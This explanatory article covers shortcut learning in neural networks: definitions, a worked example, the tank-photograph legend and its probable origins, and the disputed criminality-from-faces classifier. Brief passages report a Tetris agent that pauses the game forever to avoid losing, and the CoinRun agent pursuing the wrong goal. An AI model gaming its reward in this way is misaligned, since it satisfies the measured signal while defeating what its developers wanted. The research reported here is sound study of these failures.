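# Shortcut features in neural networks: the tank photographs, the criminality classifier and the coin-collecting agent

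## What a shortcut feature is and why an ordinary test misses it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers automatically until the network's answers fit a set of examples. A shortcut feature is something in the examples that accompanies the right answer but is not what the developers meant the network to use. If most of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, then grass is a shortcut feature for "cow". A network that relies on it will label most of the collection correctly but fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

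*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) proposed "shortcut learning" as a common name for many failures of this kind. Well-known cases include a tank detector that reputedly learned to recognize the weather and a classifier whose makers claimed it could detect criminality in faces. Another is an agent (a program that learns to act by trial and reward) in the video game CoinRun that runs to the right-hand end of a level even when the coin is elsewhere.

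### How training works

Suppose that developers want a network to sort photographs into classes. They collect N examples, each consisting of an input x (the photograph) and a label y (the right answer). The network f turns each input into an output, and a loss function ℓ measures how far that output is from the label. Training looks for the adjustable numbers that make the average loss as small as possible:

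average loss = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

The numbers start at random values. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, adjusts every number slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Minimising the average loss on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation.

The formula for the loss refers only to inputs and labels, not to cows or grass, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, whatever features they use. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training finds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem, in which two settings of a network's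 adjustable numbers both do well in training but differ on later data. Which of the two the training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random starting values.

Developers cannot write the missing instruction into the formula because they would have to state exactly which arrangements of pixels make a cow. If they could do that, they would have little need for a network.

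In a small experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or look at the position. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the objects. Shape would have worked just as well in training, so the training data didn't favor it over position.

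### Definitions

The intended feature is the one the designers wanted the network to use, such as an animal's shape. A shortcut feature predicts the label (or, for an agent, the reward) in the training data but not under the conditions where the system is meant to work. A spurious correlation links the shortcut feature to the label. This association holds in the collected data but can vanish or reverse under distribution shift, which is any difference between a network's training data and the data it later receives.

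*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut feature by two conditions. During training, it must carry information about the label that the intended feature lacks, and during use, it must carry no such information. The second condition covers a cue that has become irrelevant but excludes one whose correlation with the label has reversed, which does more damage, as the example below shows.

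*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) describes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as water birds spending more time near water than other birds do. Others come from how the data was gathered, for instance if one photographer signed all the pictures of water birds and nobody signed the rest. Collecting more photographs at random would remove only the second kind.

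Whether a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. A network meant to recognise habitats, for example, should use the water in an image.

In statistics, "spurious" has a narrower sense and describes a correlation between two variables when neither causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but each reliably predicts the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word in this sense. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on causation. More common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), has no relevance to the task (104), does harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53). A paper could fall under several headings.

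Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. They propose one that compares two features by the errors a network makes on pairs of examples where the features conflict. They prove that, under this definition, if a fully correct feature exists, any network with accuracy between zero and 100% has some shortcut feature relative to it. The definition is too broad for sorting real cases, since it makes nearly every error a sign of a shortcut.

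### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally common classes and a classifier can use two features to tell them apart. In the training data, the intended feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and disagrees in the rest because some animals are blurred or half hidden. The shortcut feature agrees with the label 98% of the time. A classifier that uses only one feature is right exactly as often as that feature agrees with the label.

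| Data | Classifier using only the shortcut | Classifier using only the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 98% | 90% |
| Held-out test from the same collection | 98% | 90% |
| New data, shortcut unrelated to the label | 50% | 90% |
| New data, shortcut agrees with the label 10% of the time | 10% | 90% |

A developer who keeps whichever of the two classifiers scores higher on the held-out test will keep the one that relies on the shortcut. A mild shift in the data won't reveal the problem either, because the shortcut classifier stays ahead until the agreement between shortcut and label drops below 90%.

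A real network can detect both features. If they go wrong independently of each other, then out of 1,000 training examples, both indicate the right label in 882, only the shortcut does in 98, only the intended feature does in 18, and neither does in 2. The features conflict in 116 examples, and the shortcut is right in 98 of those. The most accurate way to combine the features on these examples is therefore to follow the shortcut in every conflict. This gives the same answers as using the shortcut alone, so accuracy falls to the same 10% when the correlation reverses. The intended feature can affect only how confident the network is in its answer.

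In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues ran an experiment with much the same structure. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit agreed with the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured every image red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second, and 10% in the test set. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test. A network that saw the same digits in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

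A pure colour rule would have scored 10% on that test, so the ordinary network must have made some use of shape. The experimenters had also made colour the better guide, so a network trained to minimise average loss should rely on it. The stars and moons example is more troubling, because the intended feature was a perfect guide and the network still did not use it. Networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn, even when it is no more accurate.

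### Held-out, external and intervention tests

Developers usually check a trained network with a held-out test. They set aside part of their data before training, normally at random, and score the network on that part afterwards. A random split gives both parts roughly the same mix of examples, including any accidental patterns from how the data was collected. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of the data, it will do so in about 98% of each part.

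Arjovsky and colleagues trace this to shuffling data. The digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar writers. This discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the data developers use to choose between versions of a network often has the same defect. The shortcut can therefore survive every stage of selection.

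The held-out data contain some evidence of the shortcut, but it is hard to see in the average. In the worked example, the shortcut indicates the wrong answer in 20 of every 1,000 held-out examples, and the shortcut classifier gets all 20 wrong. A developer could see this by sorting the results by the cue, but would have to suspect the cue first.

An external test uses data collected separately, for example at another hospital. It can expose a shortcut that the held-out test misses, but it can also miss one, because cows in a second country may stand on grass too. A drop in the score may also have another cause, such as a different camera or a different mix of cases. Bell and Wang point out that no network could pass every conceivable external test, since for any correlation one can imagine data in which that correlation does not hold. Researchers have to decide which new conditions matter,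 and they seldom state what they decided.

An intervention test changes one feature, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the output follows the change. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this test to robot controllers that receive a camera image and a written instruction. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A, and instruction B with visual cue B. The test swaps the cues. A controller that carries out task B when it receives instruction A and cue B has followed the cue. The experimenters record how often this happens as the shortcut rate, which excludes failures to do either task. Accuracy alone would count both as errors.

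To intervene this precisely, somebody has to know which feature to change, and that usually takes knowledge of the subject. Changing the wrong feature will not reveal the shortcut.

These tests matter because a correlation in the data does not prove that a network uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, distinguishes whether a correlation exists from whether the network relies on it. An attribute has a spurious correlation with a label if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label in the training data. Many attributes may meet this definition, but the trained network may rely on only a few of them. If most of the cow photographs contain grass, researchers still have to check how the network behaves when the grass is missing, or examine what drives its output in some other way, to learn whether it relies on the grass.

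### Overfitting

Shortcut learning is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a network memorises details of its training examples that do not recur. Large networks have enough capacity to do this; Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which image networks learned completely random labels without error. A held-out test catches overfitting because the memorised details do not help on examples the network has never seen. Accuracy is therefore high on the training examples and low on the held-out ones, a gap that a pure shortcut does not produce.

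Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could implement into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on held-out data. This last set still contains both the shortcut rules and the intended one, and only data that differ systematically from the original collection can distinguish them.

A network can both rely on a shortcut and overfit. In the worked example, a large network could follow the shortcut in 980 of 1,000 training examples and memorise the other 20. It would then score 100% in training and about 98% on the held-out test, a gap few developers would investigate. Bell and Wang also find that some writers call any reliance on a spurious correlation "overfitting", so the word alone does not show which fault a writer means.

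### Reward misspecification

The other neighbouring failure, reward misspecification, occurs in agents when the training signal itself rewards the wrong thing. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Its reward function favoured this behaviour, so the fault lay with the function.

A network can learn a shortcut even when the training signal is correct for every example. The CoinRun agent received a reward only for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compare its failure to that of image classifiers that use unreliable features. Shah and colleagues likewise distinguish pursuing a wrong goal under correct feedback from "specification gaming", their term for exploiting a flawed specification.

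A simple way to tell the two failures apart is to check how the training signal would score each one. The loss function would penalise a network for calling a cow on a beach a camel, whereas the Tetris reward would still favour pausing the game. More varied training data can therefore help with the first failure, but the second requires a better reward.

Labels can be faulty in the same way as rewards. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past human decisions, and the tool preferred men. If those decisions favoured men, the tool reproduced its labels accurately, and a test against more labels from the same source would not have revealed the problem. Geirhos and colleagues count both this tool and the Tetris program as shortcut learning, so not everyone separates shortcut learning from faulty labels and rewards. The two can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*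 (2025) acknowledges that a designer may specify a goal imperfectly and that the agent may then generalise badly even from that.

### Other names for the problem

The problem is older than the name "shortcut learning", and several research communities have studied it under different names. Delzer and Bender complain that each community mostly cites its own work. "Dataset bias" emphasizes the data collection. "Simplicity bias" refers to one proposed cause, that trained networks tend to rely on the features that are easiest to learn. "Confounder" strictly means a common cause of two correlated things, but many machine-learning papers use it for the shortcut feature itself. Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving the word for the causal sense.

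"Clever Hans" comes from animal psychology. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Closer examination showed that he was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face, and he could not answer when he could not see the face. Geirhos and colleagues' list of older names also includes "the tank legend", after the story about the tank detector.

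## The tank detector that is said to have learned the weather

In the tank legend, a neural network seems to find tanks in photographs but has only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Teachers and writers have told the story since at least the early 1990s as a warning about badly chosen data. Many of them present it as fact, but nobody has produced an original report of the experiment.

The best-known printed version appeared in 1992 in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, an article by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) reprints the passage. In this version, the army wanted to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees, in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network dating from the late 1950s. The researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking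 out from behind the trees. The trained network told the two sets apart, and did equally well on pictures from both sets that had been kept out of training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and on these the network failed completely. Somebody finally noticed that the training pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

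In this story, the network passes a held-out test but fails an external one. The held-out pictures were taken on the same two days as the training pictures, so the network could classify both sets correctly by their shadows.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a "legend" and gave no source. They used it to suggest that such a network may have been following a different definition from ours. Hubert Dreyfus retold it that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words but, as Kaufman points out, without the word "legend".

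### How the versions differ

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, collected more than twenty tellings of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote one that is well known among people who study the subject. In his 2008 telling, the US Army has 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and researchers train a neural network on half of each set. The network classifies the other 100 photographs correctly, which rules out memorisation. The Pentagon then tests it on its own photographs, and it does no better than chance.

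In Yudkowsky's version, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, the reverse of the Dreyfus version. He warned readers that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true.

The table compares these two versions with five others that differ in much more than the weather: Neil Fraser's web page *Neural Network Follies* (1998), a computer science lecture at Rice University (2002), N. Katherine Hayles's essay *Computing the Human* (2006), Gordon Rugg's textbook *Using Statistics* (2007) and Blay Whitby's *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2012).

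| Version | Task | Telltale cue | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | A wood with or without tanks | Shadows; tanks on a sunny day | More pictures from the same wood |
| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with or without tanks, in the 1980s | Colour of the sky; tanks on a cloudy day | New photographs for the Pentagon |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly or enemy tanks, in the 1991 Gulf War | Glamorous publicity shots against fuzzy spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
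| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks or plywood copies | Clouds | Pictures of both kinds in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO or Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun against winter gloom on the steppes | A failed demonstration to the military |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Forest with or without camouflaged tanks | Cloudy or sunny day; tanks on a cloudy day | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Whitby, 2012 | An army range with or without tanks | Angle of the shadows; tanks in the morning | The answer was "tank" even when a dune hid the tank completely |

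People who tell the story disagree about why the network failed. Branwen notes that in some versions it fails as soon as it is tested on held-out pictures, which would suggest overfitting, because a network that had learned the weather would have passed that test. In Andrew Ilachinski's version, in *Cellular Automata* (2001), the network fails on images from outside the training set, without first succeeding on held-out ones. Either overfitting or learning the weather could explain that failure, although Ilachinski blames the lighting.

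In a video from 2011, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version that involves film development instead of weather. He described a perceptron at an American research institution that learned to separate forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them, and was right every time. A few hours later, the researchers found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, which left one set of pictures slightly darker. The perceptron was measuring the total light in the scene. Minsky gave no date and did not name the institution or anyone who worked there.

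In the same video he told a similar story about music, this time from his own experience. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach chorales from those of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that one lower corner was enough to tell the two sets apart. One set had a single whole note there, while the other, which he thought was the students', usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

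The music story is the better evidence of the two because Minsky says he found the cue himself, but it is still a recollection about an unnamed friend. He also does not describe anyone changing the notes in the corner to see whether the perceptron's answer changed, so the story is stronger evidence that the cue was in the data than that the perceptron used it.

### The probable origin

Researchers did build tank detectors in the early 1960s. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, described a two-level classifier they had developed at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania for complex targets in aerial photographs. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, explains how it worked. A filter reduced each grey photograph to a grid of 32 by 32 points, each either on or off. Twenty-four units then each computed a weighted sum of these points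 and gave 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 if it did not. A final unit combined the 24 results into one answer, tank or no tank.

The designers calculated the weights of the 24 units by linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum that best separates two groups of examples. According to Liu, the final unit learned its weights by trial and correction, but Kanal recalled that the weights at every level came from statistical methods.

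In a 1991 foreword, which Branwen reprints, Kanal recalled that the method worked "well enough in practice" that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, although the project had been unclassified until then. He and his colleagues could not publish the results, and their promised funding then went to a group working on optical filtering. Kanal was describing his own work, so his opinion of its quality needs some caution, but he describes a success. Branwen finds no mention of a failure in the 1964 paper either.

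The other half of the story's probable origin is a remark by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose company worked on image processing. In 2013, Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the tank story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

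Fredkin's remark shows at most that a shortcut was available. He could see that the pictures differed in brightness but not whether the network used the difference, and he mentions no test in his letter that determined this.

Branwen proposes that Fredkin heard a talk on Kanal and Randall's work, and that people who liked his objection repeated it until they were describing a possible flaw as an actual one. The designers could not answer the rumour by publishing more, because the Army had classified their results. Later tellers needed to explain how the researchers discovered the mistake, so they supplied an explanation, and Dreyfus published a finished version.

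This account is plausible, but the middle of the story's history is almost undocumented. The only trace from the 1980s is Chris Brew's 2017 statement that he heard the story in 1984, with pigeons in place of the network. Fredkin's tanks stood in the sun, as they do in the Dreyfus version, and this detail supports the line of descent.

The link to Kanal and Randall is less certain. "Random net" is an odd description of a system whose weights were calculated statistically. It better suits the standard perceptron, whose light sensors were wired partly at random to its first layer of units. *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), a declassified memorandum with technical papers attached, describes such a perceptron and a recognition experiment that included tanks. Fredkin may have heard a talk about that work or about another project.

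### Why the filter matters

The filter in Kanal and Randall's system was a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point in a picture with the points around it. In its usual form, it takes the four nearest neighbours and computes:

result = (sum of the four neighbours) − 4 × (the point itself)

Suppose a point has brightness 120 and its four neighbours all have brightness 100. The result is 400 − 480 = −80. If a sunnier day adds 50 to every point, the result is 600 − 680, which is still −80. An evenly lit patch gives zero whether it is bright or dark. Kanal and four colleagues noted in 1962, in a passage Branwen quotes, that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". The operation also removes gradual changes in brightness across the picture.

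A system that receives only these results cannot simply measure the total light in a scene. If Fredkin was commenting on Kanal and Randall's system, this preprocessing is strong evidence against his suggestion and against the versions of the story in which the network learned average brightness.

The filter does not rule out every version of the legend. Shadows have edges, and a Laplacian preserves edges, so a network could still distinguish a wood with sharp shadows from one without. Strong sunlight can also multiply brightness instead of adding to it. If every value in the example doubles, the result goes from −80 to −160, and a fixed threshold might switch on more points in the grid. There is separate evidence against the shadow version. Branwen observes that the photographs appear to come from an altitude too low for clouds to show, under similar and possibly controlled lighting. He also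 says he found the 1964 description of the filter hard to follow.

### How firmly the evidence rules the story out

Branwen writes in his summary that the event "probably never happened", but in his introduction he calls the story "definitely not real as usually told". The stronger claim is justified only because of the qualifier "as usually told". The usual tellings contradict one another, so they cannot all be true, but they could still come from a real mishap that gathered false details over thirty years of retelling.

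His better argument is that none of the citations leads to an original source. Writers who give a source cite another recent telling, often Dreyfus's. In *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong prompted by Yudkowsky's version, readers tried to find the original. One suggested that the source was a collection of military images recorded at Fort Carson in November 1993, but another pointed out that the story was already in print in 1992.

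Kaufman gave three reasons for thinking the story was made up. First, even the earliest sources called it a legend or possibly apocryphal. Second, it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts. Third, many people must have worked on such projects, yet none had come forward to correct it. He had assumed that the work could only have taken place five to ten years before 1992, but he withdrew that assumption in 2017 after a reader pointed him to Kanal and Randall's paper. The correction weakens his third reason, because thirty years had passed and the Army had classified the final reports of at least one project.

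Kanal's system was also not the only tank detector, so its Laplacian filter cannot rule out that another one learned the weather. In the perceptron work attached to the 1963 memorandum, a computer picked objects out of an aerial photograph by comparing each point with a square frame of points around it. It then turned each object into a black silhouette on a white ground, centred it and rotated it to a standard position. The recogniser received only the silhouette, so overall brightness would have been a poor cue for this system too. In the reported experiment, it identified 59 of 60 tanks, but these were synthesised shapes, so the result reveals little about how it would perform on real photographs.

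A second declassified document, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), reports tests of a different recogniser on real images. The recogniser had to distinguish tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects in pictures it had not been trained on. It got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, or 84.3% of all the pictures. These figures imply that about 83% of the test pictures showed tanks, so a program that always answered "tank" would have scored almost as well.

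The engineers behind the 1966 tests knew that the amount of light could matter. When they tested the equipment on triangles, squares and other plain shapes, they gave every shape the same area so that each let through the same amount of light. They describe no such precaution for the tanks. Some of the target pictures also contained opaque edges and other unrelated material. If the background pictures had less of this material, the recogniser could have used it as a cue. The engineers did not report such a failure. They suspected over-training, because they had trained the recogniser until it made no errors on its examples.

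These documents show that Kanal's tank detector was one of several, but none describes a network that learned the weather. This does not prove that no such failure occurred, particularly since some reports were secret and the surviving tests were not designed to find one. On this evidence, the story is unverified and probably false.

### Whether a modern network could make the same mistake

Branwen also asks whether an image network from 2017 could learn only average brightness. He thinks this is unlikely, though his reasons differ in how well they apply to other cues.

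One is normalisation, in which developers commonly rescale the brightness values of their pictures before training. If the program subtracts each picture's average and divides by its spread, a sunny photograph and a cloudy one end up with the same average brightness and overall contrast. Many developers instead subtract a single average for the whole collection, which leaves bright pictures brighter than dark ones. Even normalising each picture separately preserves shadows, clouds and any object that appears with the tank.

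Data augmentation gives more protection. The training program makes altered copies of each picture by shifting, cropping, flipping, tinting, brightening or darkening it, and keeps its label. If every tank appears in both bright and dark copies, brightness is no longer a reliable guide. Flipping pictures from left to right would also disrupt the cue in Whitby's version of the legend, in which the angle of the shadows separated morning from afternoon. But augmentation can only weaken cues that the alterations change, and none of these alterations would remove the clouds from a sky.

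Branwen next argues that convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time, are less likely to rely on an average over the whole image because they look for small local patterns such as edges. Developers also tend to start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then adjust it on their own smaller collection, often leaving its early layers unchanged. The network therefore starts with detectors for edges and shapes, and the further training is unlikely to replace them with a reliance on brightness.

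This pretraining does much less to prevent reliance on subtler cues. A network trained on a million varied photographs can detect sky, snow and foliage as well as caterpillar tracks. If the small collection pairs tanks with one kind of tree, the adjusted network can use the tree to identify tanks. Branwen himself mentions a convolutional network that may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

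Heatmaps, by contrast, help people find a shortcut after training. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of a picture that most influence the network's answer. Branwen cites 2017 work by Henderson and Rothe, who used the tank legend to introduce such a tool. They covered parts of a tank photograph and watched the output of an existing image network. Covering the tank's treads affected the output, but covering the sky had little effect. This was an intervention test on one picture, and it would have exposed a network that relied on the sky.

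A researcher who checks such a map can find subtle cues as well as crude ones, provided that the cue occupies a definite place in the picture. The map is harder to read when the cue is spread over the whole image, as blur or film grain would be. Branwen expects a brightness detector's map to show a scatter of meaningless points, which should alarm a researcher. He adds that military users would also want to know where the tank is in the picture, and a network that had learned only brightness could not locate it.

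Branwen's argument is convincing for brightness, which normalisation and augmentation directly alter. It is less convincing for shadows, backgrounds or marks left by the people who collected the data. He accepts that networks do learn shortcuts like these, but considers them less dangerous than badly specified rewards.

### Bubbles in the alcohol

Branwen quotes a first-hand account of one such failure by Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher. Dietterich's project trained a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials, kept in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. They photographed the insects in alcohol, where bubbles formed in patterns that differed from day to day, so each class acquired its own pattern.

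The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich said he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the original was apocryphal. His account gives no accuracy figures and reports no test with the bubbles removed. Unlike the tank story, though, it comes from a named researcher describing his own data and how he found the fault.

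He concluded that researchers should always randomise, even when they don't know what they are controlling for. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many different insects and predicted none of them. Random ordering would also have dealt with a change of lamp or a dirty lens without anyone having to anticipate it, but it could not have removed a correlation that exists in nature.

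The randomising has to happen before anyone takes the photographs, because shuffling the finished pictures would leave the same telltale bubbles in both the training and held-out sets.

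## The classifier that claimed to see criminality in faces

In November 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, engineering researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, claimed that software could tell convicted criminals from other men by their faces alone, with almost 90% accuracy. For their paper, *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, they had taken the criminals' photographs from police sources and the other men's from the web. Critics think the software detected this difference in source, perhaps by whether a man was smiling.

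Unlike the tank story, this case has named authors and a published method, so readers can check how Wu and Zhang chose their photographs and what they tested. However, Wu and Zhang printed only six of the photographs, along with some computer-made averages, so readers cannot examine the full set.

Physiognomy is the belief that a face reveals character. In the 19th century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals and concluded that they were born criminal. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) note in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that later scholars rejected his research because it lacked valid control groups, meaning suitable non-criminals to compare with the criminals. Physiognomy as a whole was discredited by the mid-20th century, according to the US National Library of Medicine. Wu and Zhang did compare criminals with non-criminals, but they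 used a different kind of photograph for each group.

### The photographs and the classifiers

Wu and Zhang gathered 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, leaving out anyone with facial hair, scars or other marks. They used a web crawler to collect the pictures of the 1,126 men they counted as non-criminals, who included waiters, taxi drivers, doctors and professors. About half of these men had university degrees.

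The other 730 men were the criminals. A city police department supplied photographs of 400 of them under a confidentiality agreement, and the other 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the public security authorities had published. Wu and Zhang write that 235 of the 730 had committed violent crimes and the remaining 536 non-violent ones, but those figures add up to 771.

The researchers cropped every picture to the face and upper neck, removed the background and scaled the result to 80 by 80 pixels. They also converted the pictures to grey and gave them all the same overall distribution of brightness. A detector that measured only the total light in a picture, like the one in some versions of the tank legend, could not have distinguished between them.

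Four kinds of classifier then learned to separate the two groups. Three were older methods that work on a list of numbers computed from each picture, such as the positions of the eye corners and mouth corners:

- Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training pictures most like the new one and copies their label.
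- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

The fourth was a convolutional network, which worked directly from the pixels.

Wu and Zhang tested all of their classifiers by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the held-out tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They then ran the whole procedure ten times with different random splits and averaged the results.

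The convolutional network did best, with 89.51% accuracy. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have scored 60.7%, the share of non-criminals in the collection. The network's AUC was 0.954. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen criminal's photograph a higher "criminal" score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The other three methods had AUCs between 0.867 and 0.930.

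Wu and Zhang took the agreement among the four methods as evidence that faces reveal criminality. But all four learned from the same photographs, so their agreement shows that the two sets of pictures differ in some way that several methods can find. A shortcut feature would produce the same agreement.

### The three facial measurements

Wu and Zhang ran a feature-selection program to find out what separated the groups. It marked areas around the eyes and mouth as the most informative. They then compared three measurements in those areas: the curvature of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle at the tip of the nose between lines drawn to the two corners of the mouth. They rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1.

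| Measurement | Criminals, average | Non-criminals, average | Difference implied by the averages | Difference given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-lip curvature | 0.5809 | 0.4855 | 19.6% larger for criminals | 23.4% larger |
| Distance between inner eye corners | 0.3887 | 0.4118 | 5.6% smaller | 5.6% smaller |
| Nose-mouth angle | 0.2955 | 0.3860 | 23.4% smaller | 19.6% smaller |

The paper's text swaps the percentages for the lip and the angle in both the first version and the final version of May 2017. The swap does not change the direction of either difference, but accounts that copy the percentages from the text will repeat the error.

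The rescaling also affects what the percentages mean. If Wu and Zhang subtracted the smallest value and divided by the range, as is usual, then 23.4% is a difference in position within that range, and the angle in degrees may differ by much less.

The two groups also overlap heavily. The variances Wu and Zhang report imply that the average angles are about 0.7 standard deviations apart and the average lip curvatures about 0.65. For the eye corners the gap is less than 0.2. A classifier using only one of these measurements would make many mistakes, so the network must have used something more to reach 89.51% accuracy.

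Wu and Zhang took their measurements from the photographs. The angle differs on average between the two groups, but they did not check whether changing the angle changed the network's answer.

### The smile hypothesis

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who taught a university course on misleading uses of data, proposed a simpler explanation in a 2017 case study, Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*. They start with where the photographs came from. People usually choose a picture for a company website or a professional profile that makes a good impression. The police have no reason to choose a flattering picture of a suspect, so one would expect more smiles among the non-criminals.

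A smile changes two of the three measurements. It widens the angle at the nose by pulling the corners of the mouth apart, and it reduces the curvature of the upper lip. The non-criminals in the collection had wider angles and straighter lips, as they would if more of them were smiling. Bergstrom and West concluded that Wu and Zhang had mistaken facial expressions for the permanent structure of the face.

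The hypothesis does not explain why the distance between the eye corners differs, since a smile should barely change it. This objection is minor because the difference is so small.

In the paper's six sample photographs, Bergstrom and West also saw three criminals who were frowning or scowling and three non-criminals who were faintly smiling. They saw the same contrast in the composite faces that Wu and Zhang had made by averaging many photographs. The composites are better evidence, since three men from each group might not be typical. Wu and Zhang, however, described the composites as hardly distinguishable.

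Wu and Zhang had also sorted the faces into subtypes, four for the criminals and three for the non-criminals, and made a composite of each. They report that 50 Chinese students, who did not know how the composites had been made, judged whether each one looked more or less like a criminal. A score of −1 meant that every student chose "criminal", and +1 meant that none did. The criminal composites scored between −0.98 and −0.28, and the non-criminal ones between 0.66 and 0.98. Wu and Zhang regarded this as agreement between their results and human intuition. The scores show that the composites differed visibly, but the students could have been responding to a stern or strained expression.

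### The reply of May 2017

The Intercept criticized the paper five days after it appeared, in *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016). In May 2017, Wu and Zhang answered their critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* and attached a revised version of the paper.

Wu and Zhang wrote that they had controlled for expressions such as smiling and sadness, but not for faint "micro-expressions" such as a relaxed or strained face. Some Western readers saw hints of a smile in the non-criminal composites. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues did not, even when asked to look for one, and said only that those faces seemed somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang suggested that the disagreement might be cultural, an idea that also interested Bergstrom and West.

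This answer does not remove the problem. If the non-criminals looked more relaxed, expression still differed between the groups, and the classifier could have used it as a shortcut. The claim to have controlled for smiles is also hard to assess, because the paper's listed criteria for choosing photographs do not include expression. The revised version adds that the men had neutral expressions when their lip curvature was measured, but it does not explain how neutrality was judged.

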